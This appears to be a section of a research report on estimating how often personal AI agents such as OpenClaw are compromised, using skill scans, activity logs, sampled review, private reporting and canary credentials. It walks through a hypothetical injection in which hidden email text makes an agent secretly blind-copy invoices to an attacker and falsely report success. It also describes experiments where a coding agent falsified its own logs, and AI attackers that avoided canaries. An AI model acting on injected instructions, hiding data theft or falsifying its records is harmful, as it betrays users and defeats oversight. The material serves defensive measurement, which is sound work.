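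Even the strict rule could misclassify devices. Several antivirus companies had flagged a Samsung app, and Samsung then fixed it without changing the version number. The researchers couldn't tell the flagged copies from the fixed ones, so they left the app out. Including it would have added 7,845 devices and raised the infection rate to about 14%.

The lists differed partly in what they counted as malware. One of the most common matches was Superuser, an app that gives its owner full control of a phone. Like many agent skills, it can be useful to someone who installs it on purpose and dangerous to someone who doesn't know it is there.

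### Measuring from the network

Researchers can also look for infections without examining any device. Malware usually has to contact its operator to receive instructions or deliver stolen data. If researchers know which servers the operator uses, a network company can count the devices that contact those servers.

Lever and colleagues measured phone malware on a large US mobile carrier's network on 21 days between April and June 2012. They examined requests to the domain name system, which translates a name such as example.com into a server's numerical address, and looked for names linked to known phone malware. They found 3,492 infected devices out of about 380 million, or about 0.0009%.

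The figure of 380 million phones exceeds the population of the United States because the researchers could recognise a device within a single day but not from one day to the next, so a phone in use on all 21 days counts 21 times. The average day had about 18 million phones. If these were the same phones every day, the infection rate depends on how often the infected ones contacted their operators. It was about 0.0009% if they did so every day, and 0.019% (3,492 of 18 million) if each did so on only one of the 21 days. We can't tell from the data which rate is closer to the truth.

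The choice of servers matters even more. About 8% of devices contacted at least one server with some history of abuse, roughly 9,000 times the infection rate. A server with a bad history can also host harmless websites, so most of those phones were presumably uninfected, and the 8% is closer to a measure of encounters than of infections.

*Uncovering the Footprints of Malicious Traffic in Cellular Data Networks* (Raghuramu, Zang and Chuah, 2015) found a much higher infection rate in another set of US carrier data. Of more than two million devices studied for a week in 2013, 0.17% were mobile devices that had set off a security alert. For Android devices alone, the rate was 0.39%. The study counted a device as infected after a single alert, and a phone could set one off by sending out its serial number or location, as well as by requesting a known malicious domain.

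They also had the carrier's records of which subscriber was using each network address at any time. Without such records, researchers may have to count addresses instead of devices, a familiar problem in measuring botnets (groups of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely). Suppose a botnet contains 10,000 home computers and each gets a new address every day. A researcher who counts addresses for a week could find 70,000. But if 200 infected computers in an office share one address, the researcher will count them as one. Counting for a single day reduces the overcount from changing addresses, but it misses computers that are switched off and doesn't correct the undercount from shared addresses.

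The Sefnit malware became unusually visible in August 2013, when its operators made infected computers install Tor, a program for using the internet anonymously. According to Microsoft, this seems to have added more than four million users to the Tor network in just over two weeks. The surge showed roughly how large the botnet was, but Tor's user count was a poor measure of infections afterwards. Antivirus programs that removed Sefnit left Tor running, so cleaned computers would still be counted.

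### What would work for agents

The phone study would be fairly easy to repeat with malicious skills. Researchers could ask a random sample of OpenClaw users to share a list of their installed skills, including the publisher and a digital fingerprint of each file, and then check the lists for skills that others had confirmed to be malicious, such as the ClawHavoc packages. This would work even if users hadn't noticed anything. The fingerprints would prevent the confusion that Samsung's app caused, because any change to a file also changes its fingerprint. The study would measure how many users have a known malicious skill, which counts only as an encounter until there is evidence that the skill did something.

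Researchers would need to decide in advance which skills count as malicious and how much evidence of harm to require. If the list of malicious skills grows during the study, they should publish the rate under both the old list and the new one. If Microsoft had published its late 2013 rate with and without Rotbrow and Brantall, readers could have seen how much of the increase came from adding them.

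They should also keep the users' skill lists and check them again later. A skill that seems harmless in March may turn out to be malicious by June, and the saved lists would show who had it in March. They would be wise to use several detectors, since the Montreal team's antivirus program was no better months later at recognising the threats it had missed.

Encounter and compromise rates should come from the same agents and cover the same attacks. Suppose researchers follow 2,000 agents for three months and find that 300 encounter at least one attack on a fixed list, and that six of those 300 are compromised. The encounter rate is 15% and the compromise rate is 0.3%. Unlike Microsoft's two rates, these can be divided to find the share of agents compromised among those that encountered an attack, which is 2%. This is a rate per agent, so it will be higher than the success rate of a single attack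 if some agents encounter several.

A close copy of the Montreal trial would probably need many more people. If outsiders compromised 1% of agents a year (an invented rate), there would be an average of 0.17 compromises among 50 agents in four months, and about 3,000 agents would be needed to average ten. Checking that many by hand every month would be very expensive, so researchers might have to automate most of the checks and examine only some of the agents closely.

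### What would not work

Scans work far less well for injected instructions, which may leave no file and be over in seconds. If a compromise lasts for less time than the gap between scans, the chance that a scan will catch it in progress is:

chance of catching it = duration of the compromise ÷ time between scans

With one scan every 30 days, a malicious skill that stays for 15 days has a 50% chance of being there when the scan runs. A theft that takes one minute has a 1 in 43,200 chance of being in progress at that moment. Daily scans would raise that only to 1 in 1,440.

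Some injections, like HiddenLayer's, leave instructions in files that the agent will read again. These files contain ordinary sentences, and the agent may change them often. A fingerprint is of little use against an attacker who can reword the instruction. A scanner would have to judge what each sentence means and whether the user wanted it there, which is much harder than matching fingerprints.

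Network measurements would miss even more. They work for malware because many infected devices contact the same few suspicious servers. An attacker who controls an agent may not need such a server, because the agent can send a stolen document from the user's email account. A network company would see an encrypted connection to a well-known email provider, as it does when the agent sends a legitimate message.

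Raghuramu and colleagues found that phones leaking private data set off far fewer alerts than phones in botnets. They could detect those leaks only because the phones sent serial numbers and locations in web requests that the carrier's systems could read.

Encounters are also harder to count with agents. Antivirus software reports the malware it blocks, but an agent that ignores a hidden instruction may continue its task without reporting it. The only evidence of a failed injection, or of a theft through the user's own email, may be any record of what the agent read and did.

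## Recording agent activity to find breaches afterwards

A record of what an agent read and did can reveal a theft months later, even if a scan of the computer would find nothing, as long as the record holds the right details.

### What the record must contain

In a hypothetical breach, a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. One message, apparently from a travel company, contains hidden text that tells the agent to remember that the user's bookkeeper wants a blind copy of every invoice, and gives an address for the copies. The agent saves this to its memory and writes an ordinary summary. Eleven days later, the user asks it to email an invoice to a client. The agent emails the client, blind-copies the attacker, and tells the user it has sent the invoice.

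| What the record holds | Entry in this case | Effect if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Content read and its source | Day 1: the email's full text, including the hidden part, and the sender | The instruction in memory looks like the user's own |
| Changes to memory | Day 1: a new line about the bookkeeper, added while the agent read that email | Nothing connects the blind copy to the email |
| Skill versions | Day 12: the invoice skill's version and a fingerprint of its files | A malicious skill could equally be to blame |
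| Tool calls with arguments | Day 12: send email to the client, blind copy to the attacker | The agent's log shows only that it sent an email, as the user asked |
| Data sent and its destination | Day 12: a fingerprint of the invoice, delivered to two addresses | Nobody can confirm what the attacker received |
| Permissions used | Day 12: standing access to the mail account, no approval requested | The user might have approved the copy |

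Arguments are the details an agent gives a tool, such as the recipient of an email. If the agent's log omits them and nobody kept a separate delivery record, an investigator could not detect this breach. The log would accurately show a request to send an invoice, a call to the email tool and a report of success. If the log omitted one of the other fields instead, the strange address would still be visible, but an investigator might decide that the user had chosen it and leave the case out of the count.

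The record also has to keep content exactly as the agent received it. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe hiding instructions inside an empty link on GitHub during a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system). People viewing the page saw only blank space, but the AI assistant read the raw text. Saving only the web address isn't enough, because the page can change, as it did in Air Security's test.

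Even a complete record shows the order of events more clearly than their cause. It might show that an agent saved a false instruction to its memory after reading an email with hidden text, but that doesn't prove the email was responsible. Investigators could replay the session with and without the hidden text to see whether the false instruction appears only when the text is there. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) found in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* that OpenClaw could respond to the same request in different ways even under fixed conditions, so investigators would need many replays.

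### What agents record today

Gruber and Hilgert compared copies of the disk from before and after each action to find what a February 2026 version of OpenClaw leaves on a computer. OpenClaw's session transcripts hold the user's messages, the agent's replies, and every tool call with its arguments and result. Deleting a session only renames its transcript, so investigators may still be able to recover it. With some models, OpenClaw hides the tool calls from the user, so the transcript can reveal a theft that the chat window doesn't show.

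An investigator with access to the disk could therefore probably find the blind copy. Other breaches would be harder to reconstruct. OpenClaw doesn't store the full input that the model received at each step, and it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. The transcript also omits changes made to memory files outside the agent's own tools. If a malicious script added a false instruction directly to memory, there would be no record of where it came from.

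Commercial products can have larger gaps. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested two proprietary agent systems in 2025 and found that developers did not always log the agent's internal activity, such as its reasoning and its choice of actions. Ordinary security monitoring also failed to flag their attacks on one system, because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

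Logging standards don't yet fill these gaps. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. The spring 2026 version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name, but the tool's arguments and results are recorded only if someone switches that on. By default, instructions, inputs and outputs are left out because they are often sensitive and expensive to store. A developer who accepted the defaults would record that the agent in the example used its email tool, but not whom it wrote to.

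OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's version, the conversation and the data source. These fields help link events, but that version of the conventions had no standard operation for changing memory. The conventions are still in development. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by August 21.

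Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found the same omission in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a final draft in September 2026.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. An agent's use determines whether the Act treats it as high-risk, and someone's inbox assistant probably wouldn't qualify.

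### Who writes the record

The agent program is the most obvious place to make a record, but three others are possible.

| Where | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Content read, tool calls, memory and skills | Anything the program fails to write down | The user, or an attacker who controls the agent |
| Model provider | Everything the program sends to the model, and the replies | Whether a tool ran and what it did | The provider, or an agent program that sends false input |
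| Connected service, such as an email provider | Messages delivered, files opened and the account used | Why it happened, and often whether the agent or the user did it | The service |
| Device or network | Programs started, files changed and connections made | Actions that take place inside online services | Anyone with full control of the device or network equipment |

The agent program can record the most activity, but it is also the easiest to corrupt. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They then made a coding agent falsify its record, leaving out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. They had given the agent a hash chain, which exposes later edits by including a fingerprint of each entry in the next. The chain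 appeared valid in all 28 runs because the entries were already false when the program added them.

A separate log of the traffic between the program and the model, and of the processes the program started, exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a harder test, the researchers first set the rules for comparing records with the log, then altered 66 records from runs with another company's model. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations. Its check for invented or altered entries raised no false alarms on 84 honest records.

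Records can also be incomplete when nobody is attacking. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejected some of the model's replies, for example when a reply requested several tools at once. It saved neither these replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 of 28 runs, and the records still looked complete.

A model provider's copy is useful because neither the user nor an attacker on the user's computer can edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the separate log exactly. But the provider's copy contains only what the agent program sends. In another experiment, the program changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before sending it to the model. The log of model traffic showed the false pass, but the log of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

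The experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to a personal agent that runs for months. They tested whether records were accurate, but people can still fail to recognise a theft in an accurate record.

Records from a connected service can fill some of the gaps in an agent's log. In a constructed case from Zhao, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail server shows four. The server's records prove that the log omits an email, but not that the agent sent it, since a person could have used the same account. Recording which program connected to the account would help to show whether the agent or a person sent the email.

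Device-level tools can connect what the agent was told with what the computer did. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the operating system, to capture encrypted model traffic and system activity. *AgentLoupe* (2026) numbers each new prompt and attaches that number to the programs, files and connections that follow from it. It reads messages just before encryption or just after decryption, and its developers say it can be adapted to OpenClaw.

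But an agent may be able to tamper with a recorder on the same computer. By default, OpenClaw's main session runs outside a sandbox, usually with all the user's privileges. Eykholt and colleagues warn that an injection could in theory change OpenClaw's code or settings and switch off security features. The recorder should run under a separate account and quickly send copies of its records off the computer, so that an attacker can't erase them afterwards.

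Few systems seem to take such precautions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to agent tracing and found that few described records that would reveal tampering. None of the benchmarks in the review tested the whole chain from the information an agent receives to the action it takes.

### Flags and the breaches they miss

Nobody can read every session, so counting compromises has to start with automatic flags. A program might flag a session if the agent changes its memory while reading a stranger's email, or sends a file to an address the user has never mentioned. Reviewers then decide which flagged sessions were compromised.

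Flags based on single steps can miss slow thefts. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built 50 artificial conversations in which secrets leaked in small pieces over 20 turns. A monitor that added up the leakage across turns caught attacks that checks on individual turns missed. The test was small and did not cover data in tool arguments, where the blind copy in the example would appear. Catching that breach might also require linking sessions eleven days apart.

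Reviewing flagged sessions shows how many flags are correct, but not how many compromises the flags missed. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents carry out 7.3 million tasks a year. Suppose each task is one session, the program flags 2,000 sessions, and reviewers confirm nine compromises. The flags caught 75% of the compromises if outsiders compromised 12 agents once each, but only 9% if they compromised 100 agents once each. Reviewers would see the same 2,000 sessions in both cases, so checking them more carefully wouldn't show which case was true.

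The missing information is in the sessions that the program didn't flag. Researchers can take a random sample of these, review them in the same way, and scale up the result:

estimated compromises = confirmed among flagged + (number unflagged × share of the sample confirmed)

The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose sessions that look suspicious, they may miss the same breaches the program misses, and they can't use what they find to estimate the rate across all sessions.

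Random review can also be inefficient. Suppose reviewers check 5,000 of the 7.298 million unflagged sessions and find no compromises. By the rule of three, up to 0.06% of the unflagged sessions could still be compromised, which is nearly 4,400 sessions across 1,000 agents. Lowering that limit to 12 sessions would take about 1.8 million reviews.

Detailed records can make the task manageable by showing which sessions could not have involved a theft. Nobody needs to read a session if no outside content could have influenced the agent and no data left it. If this leaves 73,000 unflagged sessions, reviewing 5,000 of them and finding nothing would lower the upper limit on missed compromises to 44. Finding nothing in about 18,000 would lower it to 12.

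If reviewers instead found two compromises among the 5,000, the estimate would be 29 missed compromises and 38 in total, with a 95% confidence interval for the total of about 13 to 114. The interval is wide because it is based on only two cases.

The rule for discarding sessions has to account for the agent's memory, because a session with no outside content can still be dangerous if the memory contains an instruction that came from outside weeks earlier. In the invented breach, a rule that ignored memory would discard the session in which the agent sent the blind copy. Researchers could test the rule by reviewing a small sample of the discarded sessions, but finding no compromises in that sample would rule out only a fairly high rate of compromise among them.

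Reviewers make mistakes too. When Dai and colleagues showed 20 people records with one careful alteration, majority votes identified only 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. The best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations. Spotting an altered record is a different task from spotting a breach in an unaltered one, but these results suggest that a reviewer's verdict shouldn't be treated as the truth. Researchers can mix simulated breaches into the records and count how many the reviewers catch. A later section explains how to correct a count for such errors.

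### Searching old records for new attacks

As with saved skill lists, researchers can recheck stored activity records when they learn about a new attack. They might search for an email address that collects stolen invoices. These searches take little effort, so they can cover every record, including those that no reviewer has seen.

The search works only if the records still exist and include the relevant field. If a system deletes records after 30 days, the search can't find a breach that people learn to recognise only three months later. The search will also miss an attacker who has reworded the instruction and moved to a new address. Reviewing records at random is slower, but it can reveal attacks that nobody has described yet.

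Counts for recent months will keep rising as researchers rescan the recorded activity. Suppose they can recognise half of all compromises within three months and 80% within a year. If 20 compromises happened in March, they would have found ten by June and 16 by the following March. The most recent months would always look safest, even if the true rate never changed.

Researchers should therefore assign each compromise to the month when it happened and compare monthly counts after the same delay. For example, they could compare March's count as of June with April's count as of July. Comparing March's count after a year with April's count after three months would make April look much better than it was.

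### Counting without reading everyone's mail

A record detailed enough to reveal a theft can hold private emails, passwords and documents, including messages from people who never agreed to take part in a study, which makes the record itself worth stealing. For live products that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping such content in separate storage with its own access controls. Keeping only fingerprints of the content would protect it better. Researchers could still look for exact copies of known malicious files, but reviewers could not read the content.

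Randomised reporting protects individual users much better. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the method in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Each device checks its own records to answer one question, such as whether it found a compromise this year. A random number then determines whether it sends the true answer or the opposite one. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is real, but researchers know how often devices send false answers, so they can correct the total.

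The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) controls how often a device answers truthfully. A smaller ε means more false answers and more privacy. If t is the chance of a true answer, exp(ε) is about 2.718 raised to the power ε, and y is the share of devices that send "yes", then:

t = exp(ε) ÷ (1 + exp(ε))

estimated rate = (y − (1 − t)) ÷ (2t − 1)

With ε = 1, a device reports its true result about 73% of the time. If 0.1% of devices have found a compromise, about 26.94% will report "yes", compared with 26.89% if none have. A "yes" from a particular device raises the chance that it found a compromise from 0.1% to only about 0.27%.

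That tiny gap between 26.94% and 26.89% is the whole signal, so the method needs an enormous number of devices. For n devices, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is:

standard error = √(y × (1 − y) ÷ n) ÷ (2t − 1)

A standard error of 0.02 percentage points would be a reasonable target for a true rate of 0.1%, since it gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.14%. Solving for n gives:

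n = (0.2694 × 0.7306) ÷ (0.4621² × 0.0002²) ≈ 23 million

Without the noise, the required sample would be (0.001 × 0.999) ÷ 0.0002², or about 25,000 devices. The noise needed for this level of privacy makes the required sample more than 900 times as large.

| ε | Chance of a true answer | Devices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 98 million |
| 1 | 73% | 23 million |
| 2 | 88% | 4.6 million |
| 4 | 98% | 500,000 |
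| No noise | 100% | 25,000 |

OpenClaw has roughly three million monthly users, far fewer than the 23 million needed. Choosing ε = 4 would make the study feasible, but a compromised device would then be about 55 times as likely to answer "yes" as an uncompromised one. Asking again every month with fresh noise would also weaken the protection, because someone who collected a device's answers could start to see a pattern.

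The noise also doesn't improve the device's own check. If the check misses 90% of silent breaches, an estimate from 23 million devices will be precise but will still leave out that 90%.

Secure aggregation avoids the need for most of the extra sample size. Devices hide their answers with random numbers that cancel out when a server adds everything together. Suppose device A's answer is 0, B's is 1 and C's is 0. A and B agree on the number 40, which A adds and B subtracts. B and C agree on 15, which B adds and C subtracts. The server receives 40, −24 and −15. None of these reveals an answer, but they add up to 1, the correct total.

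About 25,000 devices would then be enough. Adding noise to the total, instead of to each answer, could provide ε = 1 with a typical error of about 1.4 devices in a sample expected to contain about 25 compromised ones. But the system would be more complex, because it would have to handle devices that disconnect before their random numbers cancel and stop a hostile device from sending 1,000 instead of 1. Researchers also couldn't investigate a "yes", because they wouldn't know which device sent it.

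Both methods use on-device analysis, in which the user's computer searches the records and sends out only a result. This keeps private content on the computer, and the records can be searched again later if the computer keeps them. But researchers must send their detection rules to every device, where attackers can study them. An attacker who controls the computer could also make it falsely report that it found no breach. Human reviewers can't examine a session unless the user agrees to share it.

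Researchers can investigate most thoroughly with a panel of volunteers who agree, perhaps in return for payment, to share their full records. Reviewers can then sample unflagged sessions and follow up anything strange. The main drawback is that panels are small. With 2,000 people and a true rate of 0.1%, researchers would expect two compromised agents and a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. They would also have to protect a collection of private data that would be very attractive to attackers, much of it about the volunteers' friends and colleagues.

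### People who don't send records

All these methods describe only the agents that take part, just as Microsoft's encounter rate covered only users who had opted in. For agents, the overall rate is:

overall rate = (share taking part × their rate) + (share not taking part × their rate)

Suppose 20% of users share their records, and 0.5% of their agents are compromised in a year. The overall rate is 0.5% if everyone else's rate is the same, but 1.7% if everyone else's rate is 2%. The shared records would look identical in both cases, and recruiting more volunteers of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. With no assumptions about the other 80% of users, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 80.1%.

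The estimate could be too low if the people who share records are unusually careful about security, or too high if they are early adopters or already suspect a problem, as in the malware studies. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, such as the model, the installed skills and the number of connected accounts, but they can't be sure that volunteers and refusers with the same settings are equally cautious.

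Installations that users run themselves are hard to sample because no complete list of them exists. A company that hosts agents can draw a random sample from its customer list, but OpenClaw keeps its transcripts on whatever computer its owner chose, and many installations send no data to anyone. The internet scans described earlier find only the exposed installations. Self-run installations may also have unusual risks, since some owners are experts with strong protections and others have left an old version running on a rented server.

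Model providers could reach some of these users, because many OpenClaw installations send their requests to a large AI company. Providers would need permission to analyse the traffic and a way to tell which requests came from the same agent. They would still miss people who run a model on their own computer.

Some agents may also stop reporting because an attacker has switched off the recorder, and leaving them out would undercount compromises. Researchers should keep every agent that joined the study on the list and try to find out why any stopped reporting. Most will probably have stopped for an innocent reason, such as a new computer or a user who lost interest, but researchers can't assume that all of them did.

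## Planting canary data to detect theft

Canary data, such as the password to an account that the user never opened, can reveal a theft even if nobody recorded the theft itself. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the canary, so anyone who does has probably stolen it or bought it from a thief. Researchers give each agent a different canary so they can tell whose data the thief took. The evidence usually comes from an outside service, such as the site where the thief tries to log in, so an attacker who controls the user's computer can't delete it.

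### Kinds of canary

A canary "fires" when someone uses it in a way the researchers can see. The kinds below would all fit among the things a personal agent can reach.

| Canary | Where to plant it | What makes it fire | Likely cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | An old welcome email or a file of saved passwords | Someone tries to log in | The agent or user tries the account |
| Access key for an online service | A settings file or environment variable | Someone sends the service a request with the key | The agent tries it after its own key fails |
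| Document with a hidden link | A folder or an email attachment | A program opens the document and follows the link | The agent or a virus scanner opens it |
| Email address | The user's contacts | A message arrives | The user asks the agent to email everyone |
| Payment card | A note or saved receipt | Someone tries to charge the card | The agent pays a bill with it |

Documents are probably the least reliable of these canaries for agents. The hidden link usually points to an image on the researchers' server, which a word processor fetches when it opens the file. If an injected instruction makes the agent copy only the document's text into an email, the thief gets the contents without the link, and the researchers get no alert.

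Access keys are more promising because malicious skills look for them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes placing fake credentials in environment variables (settings that the computer passes to a running program), configuration files and the skills' own login settings to find out which skills leak them. Of 3,156 skills run in a monitored sandbox, 1,427 did at least one suspicious thing, although not all of them were necessarily stealing.

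Keys in environment variables are also hard to protect by other means. Li and colleagues point out that a skill can read these variables without leaving a trace in the computer's file-access records. A canary key would still trigger an alert if the thief used it.

### Tripwire

The best evidence that canaries can measure undiscovered breaches comes from websites. *Countering financially-motivated malicious actors on the Internet* (DeBlasio, 2018) describes Tripwire, a system that DeBlasio and three colleagues first presented in 2017. Tripwire relied on the fact that people often use the same password for a website and for their email.

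A program visited popular websites and registered accounts for invented people. Each account had its own mailbox at a major email provider, with the same password as the website account. If attackers stole a site's user list, they could try the passwords on the matching mailboxes, as they often do with real users. The provider told the team about every successful login.

The program tried 33,634 sites, but many were not in English, had no registration page or used a form it couldn't complete. The team logged in to a sample of the accounts by hand and estimated from the results that Tripwire had about 3,700 working accounts at 2,302 sites.

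Between June 2015 and the end of January 2017, strangers logged in to mailboxes linked to 19 of those sites. Only one of the 19 had publicly disclosed a breach. The largest site was an American startup with more than 45 million active customers.

That is 0.8% of the sites, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.3%. If the team had watched every site for the full 20 months, this would be about 5 breaches per 1,000 sites per year. The measured rate is slightly higher because the team registered at some sites later. UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Develop Simple Tool to Detect Website Data Breach* (2017) rounds the share up to "almost 1 percent" and suggests that hackers are likely to breach ten of the 1,000 most visited sites every year. The data don't support that estimate, which is about twice the measured rate. Only one of the 19 breached sites ranked in the top 1,000, which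 is too few to support a separate rate for popular sites.

### Why Tripwire had almost no false alarms

To log in to a mailbox, a stranger needed its address and password. Only the team, the email provider and one website had both, and the provider had defences against repeated guessing.

The team also checked whether it or the provider had leaked the passwords. It had more than 100,000 other mailboxes that it never registered at any site, and nobody logged in to any of them. By the rule of three, the false firing rate was below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the 8,352 invented identities used in the program would produce at most 0.25 false firings on average, far too few to explain logins linked to 19 sites.

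Even so, when the team contacted 18 of the sites, six replied and only one confirmed a breach. That site already knew that an attacker had cloned it. None of the sites that disputed the finding could offer another explanation. A canary shows that data got out but does little to help the owner find out how.

### Why Tripwire's result is a lower bound

Tripwire could detect a breach only if the attackers recovered a password and tried it on the mailbox. Websites usually store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, and weak passwords are much easier to recover from a hash than strong ones. The team tried to register accounts with both kinds of password at each site. At eight of the 19 sites, strangers got into the mailbox that had the weak password but never the one that had the strong password. With strong passwords alone, Tripwire would have missed at least those eight breaches.

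DeBlasio also looked at 50 publicly known breaches that Tripwire had missed. In 22 cases the team had not tried the site because it was not popular enough, and in seven the site was not in English. In the rest, the program had failed to set up a working account, often because the registration form was too complicated or required payment. Because all 50 were gaps in coverage, they don't show how often thieves steal a working canary and never use it.

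Thieves can also wait a long time before using stolen data. The one site with a publicly disclosed breach was a Bitcoin forum that attackers broke into in May 2015. The first login to Tripwire's mailbox for that site came in November 2016. If the login resulted from that breach, the canary took 18 months to detect it, and a one-year study would have missed it.

### How soon thieves use stolen logins

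The Tripwire team didn't know when or how often thieves had stolen its passwords. In *What Happens After You Are Pwnd* (2016), Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini avoided this problem by leaking passwords on purpose. They set up 100 Gmail accounts for employees of an invented company and filled each with 200 to 300 real business emails, after changing the names and dates. They posted some passwords on paste sites (public pages for sharing text) and some on hacking forums. They exposed the rest to password-stealing malware by logging in from infected computers. Then they watched the accounts for seven months.

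| Where the password leaked | Accounts | Accounts that strangers entered | Share of all visits that came within 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste sites | 50 | 41 | 80% |
| Forums | 30 | 30 | 60% |
| Malware | 20 | 19 | 40% |

In 224 of the 326 visits, the stranger logged in and did nothing else that the researchers could detect. That would still trigger a canary login. Visits to the accounts leaked through malware jumped after about 30 days and again after about 100, perhaps because the first thief had sold the passwords. A study that stopped after 25 days would have missed most of those visits.

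Strangers entered 90% of the accounts, but the share for canaries stolen from agents would probably be lower. The passwords were posted on paste sites and forums, where many people look for stolen passwords, and the researchers chose malware whose operators' servers were still running. Google had also turned off its suspicious-login checks at the researchers' request, and those checks would have blocked most of the visits. Blocking would matter less in a canary study if the researchers ran the service behind the login, because they could also count failed attempts.

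### From firings to a rate

For a theft to fire a canary, someone must compromise the agent, take the canary and use it before the study ends. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives the firing rate from real thefts, and accidents add some false firings. Rearranging gives an estimate of the compromise rate:

compromise rate = (observed firing rate − false firing rate) ÷ (chance that the thief takes the canary × chance that the thief then uses it during the study)

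As an invented example, suppose researchers plant one canary with each of 10,000 agents and 12 fire. Suppose also that thieves take the canary in half of all compromises and use a fifth of those they take, and that there are no false firings.

0.0012 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.012, or 1.2%

The 12 firings would then represent about 120 compromised agents. If only chance affected the count, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 2.1%. Larger studies would narrow that interval, and the study design described later takes up how many agents are needed. As with user reports, though, most of the uncertainty is in the two chances used to scale up the count:

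| Chance of taking the canary | Chance of using it | Compromise rate implied by 12 firings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 5% | 12% |

False firings also affect the estimate substantially. In the original example, each firing represents ten compromised agents, so excluding five accidental firings from the 12 would lower the estimate from 1.2% to 0.7%.

Researchers could measure the two chances together by copying the malware part of the webmail study, installing confirmed malicious skills on test agents that hold canaries and no real data, and counting how many canaries fire. If 20 out of 200 did, the product of the two chances would be about 10%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 15%. The skills would have to come from many different attackers, and the result wouldn't apply to injected instructions, which would need a separate test.

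### Which items a thief takes

The chance that a thief takes a canary depends on what else is there. Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for a thief who picks one credential at random from k canaries and m real credentials:

chance of taking a canary = k ÷ (k + m)

With eight real passwords and two canaries, the chance of detection is 20%. Adding six more canaries raises it to 50%, but half of the user's saved passwords would then be fake. Both chances are lower if the detector sometimes misses a stolen canary.

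The formula doesn't fit thieves who take everything. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that skills built to steal credentials search the whole file system for files containing keys or settings, then send what they find to the attacker. A canary in one of those files would almost certainly be stolen too.

A thief may not try every stolen item, though. If a thief takes all ten passwords, two of which are canaries, and tries one at random, the chance of triggering a canary is still only 20%. The estimator should then use 100% for the chance of taking a canary and 20% for the chance of using it. Using k ÷ (k + m), the canaries' share of the passwords, for both chances would make the estimated compromise rate five times too high.

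The formula also assumes that the thief doesn't prefer some items to others. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a fake online storage folder of invented finance files, cites a study in which automated scanners favoured folders with plausible names. A canary called "bank passwords" may be more tempting than any real item, while one for an old gardening forum may interest nobody.

AI attackers' choices may be even less random. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), an AI model attacked a mock database server that had a real key on a debugging page and a canary key in a backup file. In both runs with decoys, the model ignored the canary, found the real key and copied the protected records. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on the debugging page with a canary, and a different model used it in 19 of 20 sessions.

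Those results aren't directly comparable, because the second model had instructions on where to look. Both models were also small. Still, an attacker who hijacks a personal agent may use it to search the user's data, and the agent will probably stop when it finds what it needs. The number of canaries then matters less than whether one turns up in an obvious search, such as searching the user's email for "password".

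### Making fakes hard to recognise

Some thieves will know about canaries and try to avoid them. If a thief can recognise a share r of the canaries and skips those, the formula becomes:

chance of taking a canary = k(1 − r) ÷ (k(1 − r) + m)

A thief who takes one password at random from eight canaries and eight real passwords has a 50% chance of taking a canary. If the thief recognises and avoids six of the canaries, the chance falls to 20%. It can fall to zero if something identifies a real password, such as a note that the agent used it this morning. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that prompting can make AI attackers good at spotting decoy systems, so this problem could grow as criminals automate their work.

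Many canary tools fill a standard template with random characters. The result has the right format but may contain generic details, such as an address at example.com. To make fakes more convincing, *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) added details that matched each of four invented organisations, including its web domain and the names of its internal services. The paper compared 32 fakes made this way with 32 made from templates, across eight types of credential.

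The tailored fakes scored 0.78 out of 1 for believability, compared with 0.58 for the templates. In simulated scans, the chance of a fake being detected fell from 39% to 13%. But no person or real scanner judged any of the fakes. Weinberg's "human acceptance" score, which rose from 6% to 100%, was calculated using rules that added points for including the organisation's details, which the generator was designed to include. The experiment therefore shows that the method met its own scoring rules, but doesn't show whether the fakes would fool a thief.

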